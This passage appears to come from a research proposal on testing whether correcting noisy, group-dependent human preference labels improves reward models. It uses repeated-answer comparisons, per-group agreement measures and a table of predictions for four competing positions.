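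Researchers would hold back comparisons that people had answered the same way both times. If people answer by mistake 10% of the time, only 1.2% of these matching answers are the same mistake made twice. The main measure would be how often each reward model agrees with these answers, reported separately for each group and for contested comparisons. The test set should also include factual questions with verified answers, to show whether a correction removes real errors. Correcting labels that are already accurate can do harm, as it did on the Adult dataset. Researchers should also train a language model on each reward and compare the models' answers.

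The four positions predict different results:

| Position | Repeated answers | Trained reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Group correction removes errors | Some groups contradict themselves clearly more often than others | Group rates improve agreement with every group's stable choices and accuracy on verified questions |
| Group correction removes preferences | Groups are about equally consistent but disagree with each other | Rates based on the majority's answer cut the minority's support below its true share, and rates based on repeats do not |
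| Many choices are not preferences | People contradict themselves almost as often as they contradict others | Few contested comparisons survive the repeat test, so the choice of correction hardly matters |
| Each group needs its own reward | Groups have stable and different preferences | Separate rewards predict the minority's choices better than any shared reward, and shuffling the groups removes the advantage |

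The results could support different positions on different topics. The version with individual error rates should be tested first, because RGPO and RE-PO already estimate such rates.
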